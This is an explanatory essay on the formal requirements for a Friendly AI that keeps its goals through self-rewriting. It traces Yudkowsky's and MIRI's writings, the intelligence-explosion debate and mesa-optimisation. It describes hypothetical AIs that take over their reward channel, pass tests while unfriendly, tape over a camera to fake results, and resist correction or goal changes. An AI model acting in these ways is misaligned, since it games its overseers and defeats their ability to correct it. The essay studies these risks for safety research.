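# The formal requirements for an AI that stays friendly when it is smarter than humans and rewrites itself

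## Where the requirement comes from and the ideas it uses

Friendly AI is a powerful artificial intelligence that benefits humanity because of its goals. The capital F marks this technical sense, in which a pleasant manner is neither necessary nor sufficient. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Between 2001 and 2013, he and his colleagues worked out what they thought anyone would need before building such a system. They wanted an account of how to build an AI that has goals its designers know to be friendly, stays safe when it is smarter than they are, and keeps those goals when it rewrites itself.

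The wider field is now called alignment. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The requirement for a Friendly AI is narrower and much harder to meet, because good behaviour so far does not satisfy it.

### The basic terms

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, described what an AI aims at without assuming that it has a human mind, an assumption that is easy to make. In his example, a friend who knows the city drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict where the car will end up. Yudkowsky called anything that steers the world into a small region of possible outcomes in this way an "optimisation process", and he called the region its "target". An AI's optimisation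 target is therefore whatever its search over actions in fact selects for, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent can be described as maximising the expected value of that number. If the number is how many paperclips exist, the agent will choose an even chance of ten paperclips or none over four for certain, because the gamble yields five on average. Much of the early theory assumes that a very capable AI will act like this. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously maximise any such function. Human-level intelligence therefore does not require one, and it is unclear whether superhuman intelligence does.

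A specification is a statement of what a system is supposed to do, exact enough that someone can check the system's code against it. The specification for a multiplier circuit is that for every pair of input numbers, the output is their product, and engineers can prove that a chip design meets it. Nobody has a comparable statement for "good for humanity". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity" in a quick summary, but added that he meant it to make sense to fellow humans, not to a young AI. The phrase gives a sympathetic reader a rough idea of what he had in mind, but nobody can check a program against it.

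The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It would outdo the best chemists at chemistry and the best negotiators at negotiation, so a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but does nothing else does not qualify.

Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI improves the system that makes its next improvements. For example, an AI might rewrite the routine it uses to search for better code, and the new routine would then find the next improvement sooner. People do something like this when they study, but only to a degree, because, as Yudkowsky observed, the brain that does the studying is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. The idea goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which Burden reproduces. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at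 every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The demand for Friendly AI is an attempt to turn that condition into something an engineer could work on.

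Each new version of an AI that rewrites itself is a successor to the one before. A property meant to hold through every change is an invariant. For example, if a program sorts a list only by swapping pairs of items, the list still contains the same items after any number of swaps. The invariant that matters for a Friendly AI is its target.

### From 2001 to 2013

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky applied the term "Friendly AI" to every AI that makes real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including AIs far smarter than humans. He concluded from this that no solution may depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a solution may work well for a while and then fail completely. A design that is safe only because the AI has not yet found the hole in its supervision stops being safe once the AI finds it. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody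 can restrain the AI by force.

The document is less clear-cut about what has to stay fixed. Yudkowsky imagined a planet whose inhabitants quarrel over which side of the road to drive on, although both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller there would send cars to whichever side produces fewer accidents, so its actions would depend on the facts but its aim would not. He added that if a later researcher wrote a better theory, based on a different philosophy, a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would redesign itself to follow that theory. He was describing an ideal and said he was leaving design trade-offs aside. Still, it means that from the start the thing to be preserved was not simply the definition the programmers had typed in. According to Burden, Yudkowsky later regarded most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete.

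Three years on the problem had a list. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wrote that Friendly AI requires three things:

1. solving the technical problems of maintaining a well-specified abstract invariant in a goal system that modifies itself;
2. choosing something nice to do with the AI;
3. designing a framework for an abstract invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species.

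He ranked the three tasks by difficulty. Keeping the invariant was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", choosing something nice was harder, and finding a safe kind of invariant was "the hard part". For example, an AI whose invariant is a reward button, which users press when it pleases them, may go on to fill the solar system with ever larger representations of total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile may end up with a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well. In both cases the invariant could hold perfectly through every rewrite, which would preserve the wrong goal.

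Yudkowsky also listed easier projects that would end in human extinction. A team might find a few techniques by trial and error, without knowing why they work, and combine them into a system that improves itself. It might use directed evolution, which doesn't preserve any target. Or it might achieve self-improvement by strict deduction, preserving the invariant at each step, but not understand enough to choose an invariant that does what the programmers think it does. More computing power makes all of these easier, but in his view it doesn't help with Friendly AI. Most of the essay is about what the AI should aim for. He proposed, roughly, that the AI should act on what humanity would want if humanity knew more and thought faster. He was rather apologetic about this focus, because he thought such arguments were fun but mostly a distraction while nobody could make an AI aim at anything in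 particular.

The next main statement was Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. When he announced the draft, Yudkowsky called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the 2001 document to it.

The chapter adds an emphasis on knowing that the AI will be beneficial. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky described the task as creating one particular optimisation process "whose beneficial effects can legitimately be asserted". He compared this to civil engineering. Engineers can't say whether an arbitrary heap of steel will carry thirty tons, but they need only one design that they can prove will carry it. He feared that AI would instead be a pile of working algorithms whose makers vaguely expected the result to be nice.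 He thought people could survive not knowing how to build a Friendly AI, as long as they recognised that they didn't know.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky also answered the most common objection of the time, that any sufficiently powerful AI could edit its own source code and so remove whatever its makers had put there. He replied that this confuses ability with motive. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die. An AI could still change its goals by mistake, and for this case he pointed to chip design, where engineers guide a theorem-prover through a formal proof and a simple program checks every step. A proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten if a machine checks it. He suggested that an AI that could both invent designs and verify them to that standard might remain "knowably stable in its goals" after a large number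 of changes to itself. He based this hope on an analogy and explicitly declined to work it out in the chapter.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes a Friendly AI as one with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". Someone inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, might well establish that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones, but could not establish that it will beat Garry Kasparov. The paper suggests that one might similarly guarantee what an AI is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself, without guaranteeing the results. An AI can recover from a failed tactic by updating its model of the world and trying again, but a bad edit to its own goals may leave it with no reason to undo the edit.

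MIRI's 2013 post *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* said the main danger came less from villains than from the fact that no one knew how to create a self-modifying AI with "known, stable preferences". It called for a goal system that stays invariant "through a billion sequential self-modifications", but conceded that much of the necessary work was so basic that researchers could not describe how to do it even with infinite computing power. Stable self-improvement was one of its two examples of such work. This is hard to reconcile with the 2004 judgement that keeping the invariant was the part that looked straightforward in theory.

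None of these texts contains the three-part wording that this subject began with. The 2010 phrase comes closest, though it only implies who has to know what. The insistence on safety far above human level dates from 2001, and the distinction between a lasting invariant and a good one dates from 2004. The emphasis on justified knowledge comes from the risk chapter. The requirement is best read as a composite of work by one small group, most of it by one man, and not as a theorem or a standard agreed on by the field.

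### The premises behind the demand

MIRI gave five theses to explain why it thought such a strict requirement was necessary, and presented them as claims about purely factual questions. The post mostly states the theses and refers to other papers for the arguments.

The intelligence explosion thesis holds that a sufficiently smart AI can get large returns from things it can do quickly, such as improving its own algorithms or acquiring more server time, and can reinvest those returns. The process would reach very high levels of intelligence before it ran out of such opportunities. This thesis is the main reason for requiring that friendliness survive self-rewriting. If a long series of rewrites happens faster than people can inspect them, any property the final system must have needs to be secured before the rewriting begins. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and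 Helm describe the proposed remedy as giving the AI goals that match what we want before it improves itself beyond our capacity to control it.

The orthogonality thesis holds that agents with almost any set of preferences are possible, including one that cares only about the number of paperclips, and that they can be highly capable and rational in pursuing those preferences. This supports the requirement for a target that is known to be friendly, because it implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a machine will work out what is right and do it. The thesis also implies that friendly preferences are possible, and MIRI relied on it for the claim that a Friendly AI can be built. But because it only concerns which agents can exist, it doesn't give the probability that a particular method of building AI will produce bad preferences.

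The thesis of convergent instrumental goals, which holds that most final goals make certain intermediate goals useful, fills part of the gap. An AI has a use for matter and energy whether its goal is to produce happy beings or paperclips. Omohundro (2008) argued that a system which considers the future consequences of its actions will be motivated to understand and improve itself, because the benefits of a good self-modification last for the whole of its future. He also listed drives to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals. The case for safety above human level is that an AI with no dislike of people may still take what they need to live, and the more capable it is, the less they can do about it. The drive to protect its goals also bears on stability, but it would preserve a mistaken goal as well as a good one.

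The last two theses concern value. Complexity of value is the claim that even an idealised account of human preferences has high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the shortest program that could produce it is long. Fragility of value is the claim that getting a goal system 90 per cent right does not yield 90 per cent of the value. MIRI compared this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not connect the caller to a person who is 90 per cent similar. It also gave the example of an alien species that shares nearly all human values but is much less prone to boredom, and so might spend most of its computing power replaying one excellent experience over and over. Complexity makes the friendly part of the requirement hard to write down, and fragility explains why the designers would have to *know* they had got it right and why they could not tolerate even a little drift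 at each rewrite.

Together the theses make the requirement look reasonable, but the argument has a weakness. MIRI argued from the complexity of value that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing we regard as worthwhile, whereas developers do not choose utility functions at random. How far the conclusion applies to AI that people actually build depends on how close their methods come to the intended target, and on whether value is as fragile as the phone number analogy suggests.

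### The dispute over the intelligence explosion

The first of the five ideas, the intelligence explosion, has drawn the longest argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. The argument is largely about the words "fairly rapidly." Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged that every improvement makes an AI better at finding more improvements, but that the easiest ones come first and later ones take more effort.

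Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team brought to a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Whether the reaction sustained itself depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. In the analogy, *k* is the number of further improvements that one self-improvement triggers. Counting itself, a single improvement then leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements, which adds up to 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. At Yudkowsky's figure of 0.9994, the process dies out after about 1,667 improvements, but at 1.0006 the sum has no limit. A tiny change in the design can therefore have an enormous effect on the outcome, and slow progress by human researchers is no evidence that an AI's own progress would be slow.

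The arithmetic is sound, but it treats *k* as a constant, and sceptics argue that *k* should fall as the easy improvements run out. Nobody in this early literature measured it. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected rapid improvement because plenty of spare hardware might be available when the software arrives, and because humans are probably near the bottom of the range of minds able to build a technological civilisation. These reasons suggest that AI could surpass human intelligence, but they don't establish how hard each further improvement would be.

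Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued the sceptical side in a long exchange that MIRI collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one comparison, he imagined a firm called UberTool that claims its tools for making better tools will let it outgrow the rest of the economy. An investor would doubt this, and Hanson thought a similar claim about a single AI project deserved the same response. The comparison works well if improvements to AI come from many places and build on one another slowly, but less well if one system can do most of the relevant work itself. Whether one system can do so is now partly an empirical question, since AI systems already do some of the research that goes into their successors.

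More recent doubts are about whether an AI would improve itself, rather than whether it could. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that self-improvement is substantially less likely than the standard accounts assume. Those accounts reason that an AI able to improve itself will do so, because better capabilities serve almost any goal. But they serve the AI's goal only if the improved version still has that goal. An AI that cannot tell whether its goal will survive is in much the same position as the human designers, and has the same reason to hold back.

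If the sceptics are right, the requirement is somewhat less urgent. Slow improvement would give people time to examine each version before it builds the next, which would weaken the case for settling everything in advance. An AI smarter than humans would still need to be safe, because, as Salib himself notes, humans might build a dangerous superintelligence without any help from AI.

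## The three parts stated exactly, and why no two are enough

Yudkowsky (2005) tried to define the requirement in *Technical definitions of FAI* (Friendly AI), a message of about a page to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. He openly left parts of it unfinished, but it divides the work more carefully than his list from the year before, and an exact version of the whole requirement can start from it.

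### The 2005 definition

He wrote the message for readers who knew his essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, which explains what he meant by "technical". A technical model makes sharp predictions, meaning that it puts most of its probability on a few outcomes. Suppose one theory gives a 90 per cent chance that the price of a bag of walnuts ends in 51 cents, and another gives a 90 per cent chance that it ends somewhere in the fifties. If the price ends in 51, both theories were right, but the result favours the sharper one by ten to one, because the vaguer theory spread its 90 per cent evenly over ten numbers and so gave 51 only 9 per cent.

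The confidence also has to be calibrated. When a calibrated person is 98 per cent sure of each of a hundred things, about two of them turn out to be false. But anyone can be calibrated on yes-or-no questions by answering "50 per cent" every time, so useful knowledge has to be sharp as well, with probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent.

For a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky wanted a calibrated and confirmed model that puts essentially all of its probability on friendly outcomes. The model need not predict which friendly outcome will happen, just as the passenger on the way to the airport need not predict the turns. He meant this assurance to follow from the starting code, the starting data, and chips that work as specified. He also wanted the AI's designers to estimate the probability of a faulty transistor or a mistaken chip specification, and to ensure that a single flipped bit could not destroy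 the system.

He then proposed defining Friendliness, in this technical sense, as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". The designers would write the technical model into the AI and have it verify its own code.

He pointed out that this definition is too broad. It does not help a designer choose the right invariant, and a designer who has chosen well may still write down something with a different meaning. So he wanted a way to check the invariant against the programmers, as well as the code against the invariant. The AI would treat its programmers' fallible thinking as one of the causes that produced it, examine all of those causes, and report "anything that a human being would call a mistake". He hoped for perhaps 90 per cent confidence in this link, compared with near-certainty about the transistors. He also wanted the checking procedure itself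 to be checked in the same way.

Yudkowsky said he was still trying to figure this part out. One difficulty is that an AI can report what a human would call a mistake only if it already understands what humans mean by one and is willing to tell them. If the programmers got either of those wrong, the same error will spoil the report. A simple program can check each step of a formal proof regardless of who wrote it, but nobody has a simple program that checks whether an invariant matches what somebody had in mind.

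The message ends by dividing the task into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants such that someone can prove a self-improving optimiser stays within them.
2. Given one of these invariants, design an optimiser that proves it will follow it.
3. Devise a formal procedure for translating a human intention, such as carrying out the collective volition of humankind, into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

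The proof in problem 2 may assume, for example, that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. Problems 1 and 3 constrain each other, because the class of provable invariants must include whatever the translation procedure produces. In 2004, Yudkowsky mentioned proving the wrong invariant as one of several ways to wipe out humanity. Problem 3 made avoiding that mistake a separate research problem.

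### The requirement as one claim

The 2005 message defines a property of an AI and also describes the confidence its designers should have. Combining the two, and adding the insistence on safety far above human level, gives a single claim. The wording here is a reconstruction, and none of the early texts puts it this way:

Before launch, the designers have enough evidence to be nearly certain that every version in the chain, at every level of ability, will produce outcomes in the friendly set.

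The chain consists of the version the designers launch, its successors, their successors, and so on. The friendly set contains the outcomes that are good for humanity, however "good" is defined. "Nearly certain" replaces "prove" because a proof can cover the code but not the physical chips or the match between the code and what people intended.

To establish the claim, the designers would have to establish four others:

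- Specification: strong pursuit of the target leads to friendly outcomes.
- Implementation: the first version has that target.
- Preservation: any version that has the target makes only successors that have it too.
- Knowledge: the designers hold the other three claims with calibrated confidence.

Implementation and preservation together form a proof by induction, the method mathematicians use to prove that something is true of every whole number. They show that it is true of the first number, and that if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next. Here the launched version is A₀, its successor is A₁, and so on. Implementation gives A₀ the target. Preservation applied to A₀ gives A₁ the target, preservation applied to A₁ gives A₂ the target, and the same step covers every later version. Specification means that any version with the target produces friendly outcomes, so nobody has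 to inspect the millionth version or even be able to understand it. The argument is equally short for two rewrites or a billion, which explains its appeal to people who expected a great many.

However, induction can prove that a property is preserved whether or not the property is worth having. A program that sorts a list by swapping items never loses one, but the same is true of a program that swaps items at random and leaves the list unsorted. Somebody has to show separately that the preserved property leads to the wanted result, and in Friendly AI this is part of specification.

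This step is easy to overlook because Yudkowsky described the guarantee in two ways. In 2005 he wanted assurance about outcomes. In a 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that the guarantee covers the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, not external consequences. A proof about the criterion could hold through every rewrite without establishing anything about what happens to people. Specification has to connect the criterion to the consequences at every level of ability the chain might reach.

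Preservation is demanding because it covers versions that don't exist yet. As worded, it probably also assumes too little about each version, since an AI may want its successor to share its target and still make a mistake when it writes the successor's code. Each version therefore has to pass on both the target and enough skill at checking changes to avoid losing it. Similarly, mathematicians often have to prove a stronger statement than the one they want because induction fails for the weaker one.

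*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems built on large models, warns that when an AI revises the mechanism that selects its successors, people need to recheck the guarantees they established for the old mechanism. The survey cites experiments in which alignment-related outcomes shifted over a limited series of updates, and it calls the behaviour over longer series an open question. Its standard is slightly looser than strict preservation because it allows goals to change when humans authorise the change. Under strict preservation, an AI that let its makers correct a mistaken target would fail, unless accepting such corrections was part of the target from the start.

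*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also distinguishes implementation from preservation, treating verifying a fixed system and verifying that safety survives self-modification as separate problems. It argues that no algorithm can solve either problem for a fully general AI. The argument relies partly on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. Theorems of this kind rule out a universal checker but still allow proofs about a particular program. The 2005 message requires only one design, which its makers would choose because they could prove things about it.

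The four problems of 2005 match the four claims only loosely. Problems 3 and 4 together make up specification, since the designers need a good intention and an invariant that captures it. Problem 2 covers both implementation and preservation, because an optimiser that provably follows an invariant follows it from the start and continues to do so. Problem 1 is a precondition for problem 2 and limits which targets the designers can use. None of the problems covers knowledge separately, although the message's references to proof and verification presuppose it. The reconstruction's main change is to make knowledge a separate claim, because a system can satisfy the other three claims without anyone having good reason to think it does.

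Trying to get around one of the claims tends to make another matter more. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even when a suitable target exists, certifying that a system meets it across open-ended conditions is generally infeasible. A developer could respond by building the system to be aligned during training, instead of checking the finished model. According to the paper, alignment then depends on the reward models, preference data and written principles, so the difficulty moves into the specification.

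### Three systems that each fall short

The original demand has three parts. The target must be known to be friendly, the AI must stay safe above human level, and both must remain true after the AI rewrites itself. Whether the first two are separate depends on what "friendly" means. If it means that the target stays harmless however strongly an AI pursues it, then safety above human level follows. If it means only that pursuing the target does good at the AI's present ability, which is as much as the designers can observe directly before launch, then the two are separate. The cases below use this second meaning.

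An AI's designers could know its goal and prove that the goal survives every rewrite, yet the AI might be safe only while it is weak. Yudkowsky's example is a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises reward. This version could run on real hardware and improve itself while stably keeping the invariant "maximize reward channel". At first, it may have no better way to get reward than to please the people who press a big green button. Later it might alter the reward channel to mean an internal counter that it can easily increase. The formal definition would still match, so the theorem would be true, but the designers would have "proved something unhelpful". Even if the reward channel kept its intended meaning, the AI would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, without taking human lives into account.

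Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2003 about Bill Hibbard's proposal to train an AI to value human happiness as it appears in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that quintillions of tiny mannequins would also satisfy this goal, and that the AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with them. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that a truly intelligent mind would not do this, because its model of the world would connect happiness with family life, enough food, freedom and friends. He compared this to the way a baby's simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich set of values about its mother. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

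This is a fair description of people, but it doesn't show that a machine would develop the same way. With a better model of the world, the AI can learn what produces smiles, including the mannequins, but that doesn't determine whether it will care about the friends and the freedom or only about the smiles. Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any definition of values tied to something observable. If so, specification is very hard to establish, which is a reason to doubt that people can meet the requirement, but not to leave specification out of it.

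In the next case, the target is good but the rewriting is careless. The designers know that the first version has a friendly target, and this version would be safe with any amount of power. It improves by making random changes to its code and keeping those that pass a test of ability. A variant that has lost some of its concern for people passes this test as easily as one that has kept it, so the target can drift. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described a similar process as the default, though he imagined it starting with an AI that was already unfriendly. The AI improves itself haphazardly and its values drift until it becomes smart enough to guarantee its own improvements. Whatever values it has at that point become permanent.

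An AI with a friendly target would have good reason not to improve itself by lottery if it understood the danger to the things it cares about and controlled how its successor came about. But an outside training process might make the changes, or the AI might not yet be capable enough to foresee their effects. The case is therefore more plausible for an early version than for a very advanced one.

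In the remaining case, a team trains a system that happens to have a friendly target, would stay safe at any level of ability, and passes its target on to every successor. Nothing goes wrong, but the team's only evidence is its test results, and an unfriendly system that behaved well under test would have produced the same results. Suppose a hundred teams are in this position and seventy of them have good systems. Because every team has the same evidence, none of them, including those seventy, is entitled to more than 70 per cent confidence that its system is good.

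*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a reason to take this case seriously. It argues that a system that "merely seems" to meet the challenges of alignment does not justify confidence, however much it is tested. People should also understand precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The paper cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead, the algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The output looked like that of a working oscillator, but the circuit would presumably have stopped working without computers nearby.

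Humanity would be just as well off with a lucky system as with a proven one, so two parts out of three are "not enough" in two different senses. The reward-maximiser will probably do great harm once it is powerful, and the random rewriter may well do so too. The lucky system does no harm, but its makers can't tell it from a harmful one when they have to decide whether to launch it.

The word "known" in the original wording also obscures another way to fail. A team could describe the right target perfectly and then train a first version that has a different one. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has the values its makers intended. Implementation is therefore a separate claim in the reconstruction, which has four claims where the demand had three parts.

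### How doubts accumulate

The designers need all the claims to be true together, so modest doubts about each one combine into a serious doubt about the whole. As Yudkowsky wrote in 2004, "To win you need to win on every critical stage of the problem." He compared the problem to that of revolutionaries, most of whom never get past planning the new order in cafés. Most of those who win power then fail at being nice.

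Suppose the designers are 90 per cent confident in each of the four claims, and the claims are independent. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, so the designers would be launching with about a one-in-three chance that at least one claim is false. To be 99 per cent confident overall, they would need about 99.75 per cent confidence in each claim. Knowledge fits a little oddly here because it is a claim about the other three, so its probability is taken to be the chance that the team's methods of checking are sound.

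The claims are unlikely to be fully independent. A misunderstanding of what the target means, for example, could undermine both specification and preservation. If the failures tend to occur together, the overall probability is higher than 0.66, but it can't exceed 0.9, the probability of any one claim. If no two failures occur together, it drops to 0.6. However the claims are related, 90 per cent confidence in each falls well short of near-certainty about the whole.

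The 2005 message has the same difficulty. Yudkowsky wanted a friendly outcome to be nearly certain, but he was prepared to accept a probability of about 90 per cent that the invariant the programmers write matches what they intend. That leaves about a one-in-ten chance that the AI keeps an invariant its makers didn't intend, however good the proof is. Such an invariant might be harmless, but anyone who accepts that value is fragile has little reason to expect that. The 90 per cent was only an illustration, but the designers would still have to make the match much more reliable or give up near-certainty.

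Soares and Fallenstein made more allowance for error in the three challenges they named: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, formally specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers improve its design, "given that mistakes in early AI systems are inevitable". Reliable pursuit corresponds roughly to implementation and preservation, and beneficial goals to specification. Help with fixing mistakes has no counterpart among the four claims, since a team that had established all four would have no serious mistake left in the target. Soares and Fallenstein included it because they didn't expect the early designers to get that far.

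### Knowing once for every version

Much of the requirement's strength comes from the order of "some" and "every". There must be some body of evidence, available before launch, that justifies confidence in every later version. A weaker requirement reverses the order, so that for every version there must be some evidence, available by the time that version is built, that justifies confidence in it.

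The weaker demand lets people learn as they go. They could study the fifth version for a year before allowing it to build the sixth, correct any mistakes they found in it, or use its help to develop better tests. The stronger demand is much harder to meet because people must have everything they need on the first day, including knowledge about machines that nobody can yet describe.

The same reversal matters for probabilities. We can be nearly certain that each version is friendly without being nearly certain that they all are, because small risks at each rewrite can add up to a large one.

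One reason to make the stronger demand is that an intelligence explosion could be too fast for people to correct the AI. Another is that the AI might prevent people from correcting it, however slowly it improves. In either case, people can act only on what they knew at the start, and the weaker demand gives them nothing more to act on.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a deliberately weaker definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents and can safely get the main benefits of their abilities, without AIs escaping human control on a large scale. He explains why he does not adopt several stricter standards. One, "safety at all scales", would mean being able to go on safely to the most powerful AIs anyone could ever build. Another, "permanent safety", would mean never losing control at any later time.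 The Friendly AI requirement includes something close to both, and adds that the designers should know they have met them before they start.

Carlsmith thinks it is fairly clear that humans should get help from the first safe superintelligent systems rather than try to work out in advance every challenge of building the most powerful AIs possible. He argues that if those systems tried their hardest and couldn't find a safe way to go further, humans working alone would not have found one either. He sees the wish for permanent safety as an attempt to control the future too tightly. He also doesn't assume that nobody could contain or correct a superintelligence, one of the assumptions that make the stronger demand look necessary.

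He acknowledges that his approach still depends on the first of these systems being safe and willing to help keep the next generation safe. This resembles preservation, but people would need to establish it for only one generation at a time, with new evidence each time.

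## What an optimisation target is and what would make one friendly

The specification and implementation claims both concern the first version's target, so they depend on what counts as a target. An AI's optimisation target can differ from all the things its "goal" may mean in everyday speech: what its makers wanted, what they wrote down, what they rewarded, what the AI says it wants, or what it usually does.

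### Targets, objectives, rewards and behaviour

Suppose a company trains a robot to clean an office. The engineers want clean floors, but their written objective is to minimise the dirt visible to a ceiling camera, because software can measure that. After each action during training, the software turns the camera image into a number, called the reward signal, and adjusts the robot's control program to make actions that led to high numbers more likely. The robot soon sweeps well, and if it can talk, it may say that it likes clean floors.

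A cleaning robot's search over actions might select for clean floors, a clean camera image, a high reward number, or sweeping for its own sake. All four lead to much the same behaviour as long as the robot can't reach the camera. Given a ladder and a sheet of white paper, a robot that aims at a clean image could tape the paper over the lens, while one that aims at clean floors would have no reason to. The target therefore includes what the system would select in situations it has never encountered, and a record of its past behaviour always fits more than one target.

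The reward used to train a system is especially easy to mistake for the system's target. Muehlhauser and Helm said that the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which learn from reward, had the single goal of maximising expected reward. They warned that such an agent may take over its own reward function, and contrasted it with a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. Their description fits an idealised agent that plans how to get reward, but not necessarily a trained system. The training software uses the reward to change the program, which may end up aiming at reward, at something that usually came with it, or at nothing in particular.

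Some systems have no target in the strict sense. A program that looks up every move in a table could behave exactly like one that searches for good moves, until the two meet a situation that isn't in the table. Only the program that searches can then find a new route to the same end.

### From coherent choices to a utility function

Early theorists usually described the target as a utility function, partly because of an argument about consistent choice. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. If it starts with a cherry, a trader can offer it a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny, then the cherry for the apple and a penny. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with the same cherry and three fewer pennies.

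*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*, so its preferences can't run in a circle. If an agent has coherent preferences over a finite list of outcomes, we can number the outcomes so that a preferred one always has the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 2 and 1.

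An agent's choices between gambles can put numbers on its preferences. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Continuity requires that if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, some gamble between *x* and *z* is as good as *y*. Independence requires that if the agent prefers *x* to *y*, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. If the agent finds *y* as good as a 70 per cent chance of *x* and a 30 per cent chance of *z*, then *y* is worth 0.7 on a scale where *x* is worth 1 and *z* is worth 0.

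Many people concluded from this that a very capable AI would look like an expected utility maximiser, since it would stop making choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. But any behaviour maximises some utility function. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in 2018 with the example of a robot that only twitches. If a utility function gives 1 to the exact history in which the robot twitches as it does and 0 to every other history, the robot maximises it. The agent with the fruit could likewise be maximising a utility function that values trading in circles.

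We therefore can't predict what an AI will do from the theorem alone. The theorem rules out behaviour only if we limit what the utility function may depend on, for example to the fruit and money the agent ends up with, and we need evidence about the agent to justify that limit. Still, a short utility function that correctly predicts choices we didn't use to construct it is much more informative than one that merely lists everything the agent did, which is useless for prediction.

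Completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options, is also open to doubt. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, even after a small increase in the law salary. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the increase would have made law the better choice. An agent with gaps like this can still avoid losing money to a trader by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, so an agent need not rank everything on a single scale to avoid exploitation.

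### How training can produce a different target

Modern AI developers don't write a utility function and install it. They train a system on an objective and get whatever the training produces. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, gave the standard account of how the result could have a target of its own. They called the training process the base optimiser and what it selects for the base objective. If the trained system itself searches for actions that meet some criterion, they called it a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

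Human beings are the usual example. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and in the process produced brains that search for plans. Those plans aim at food, sex, status and other things that used to go along with having descendants, and even people who understand evolution use contraception.

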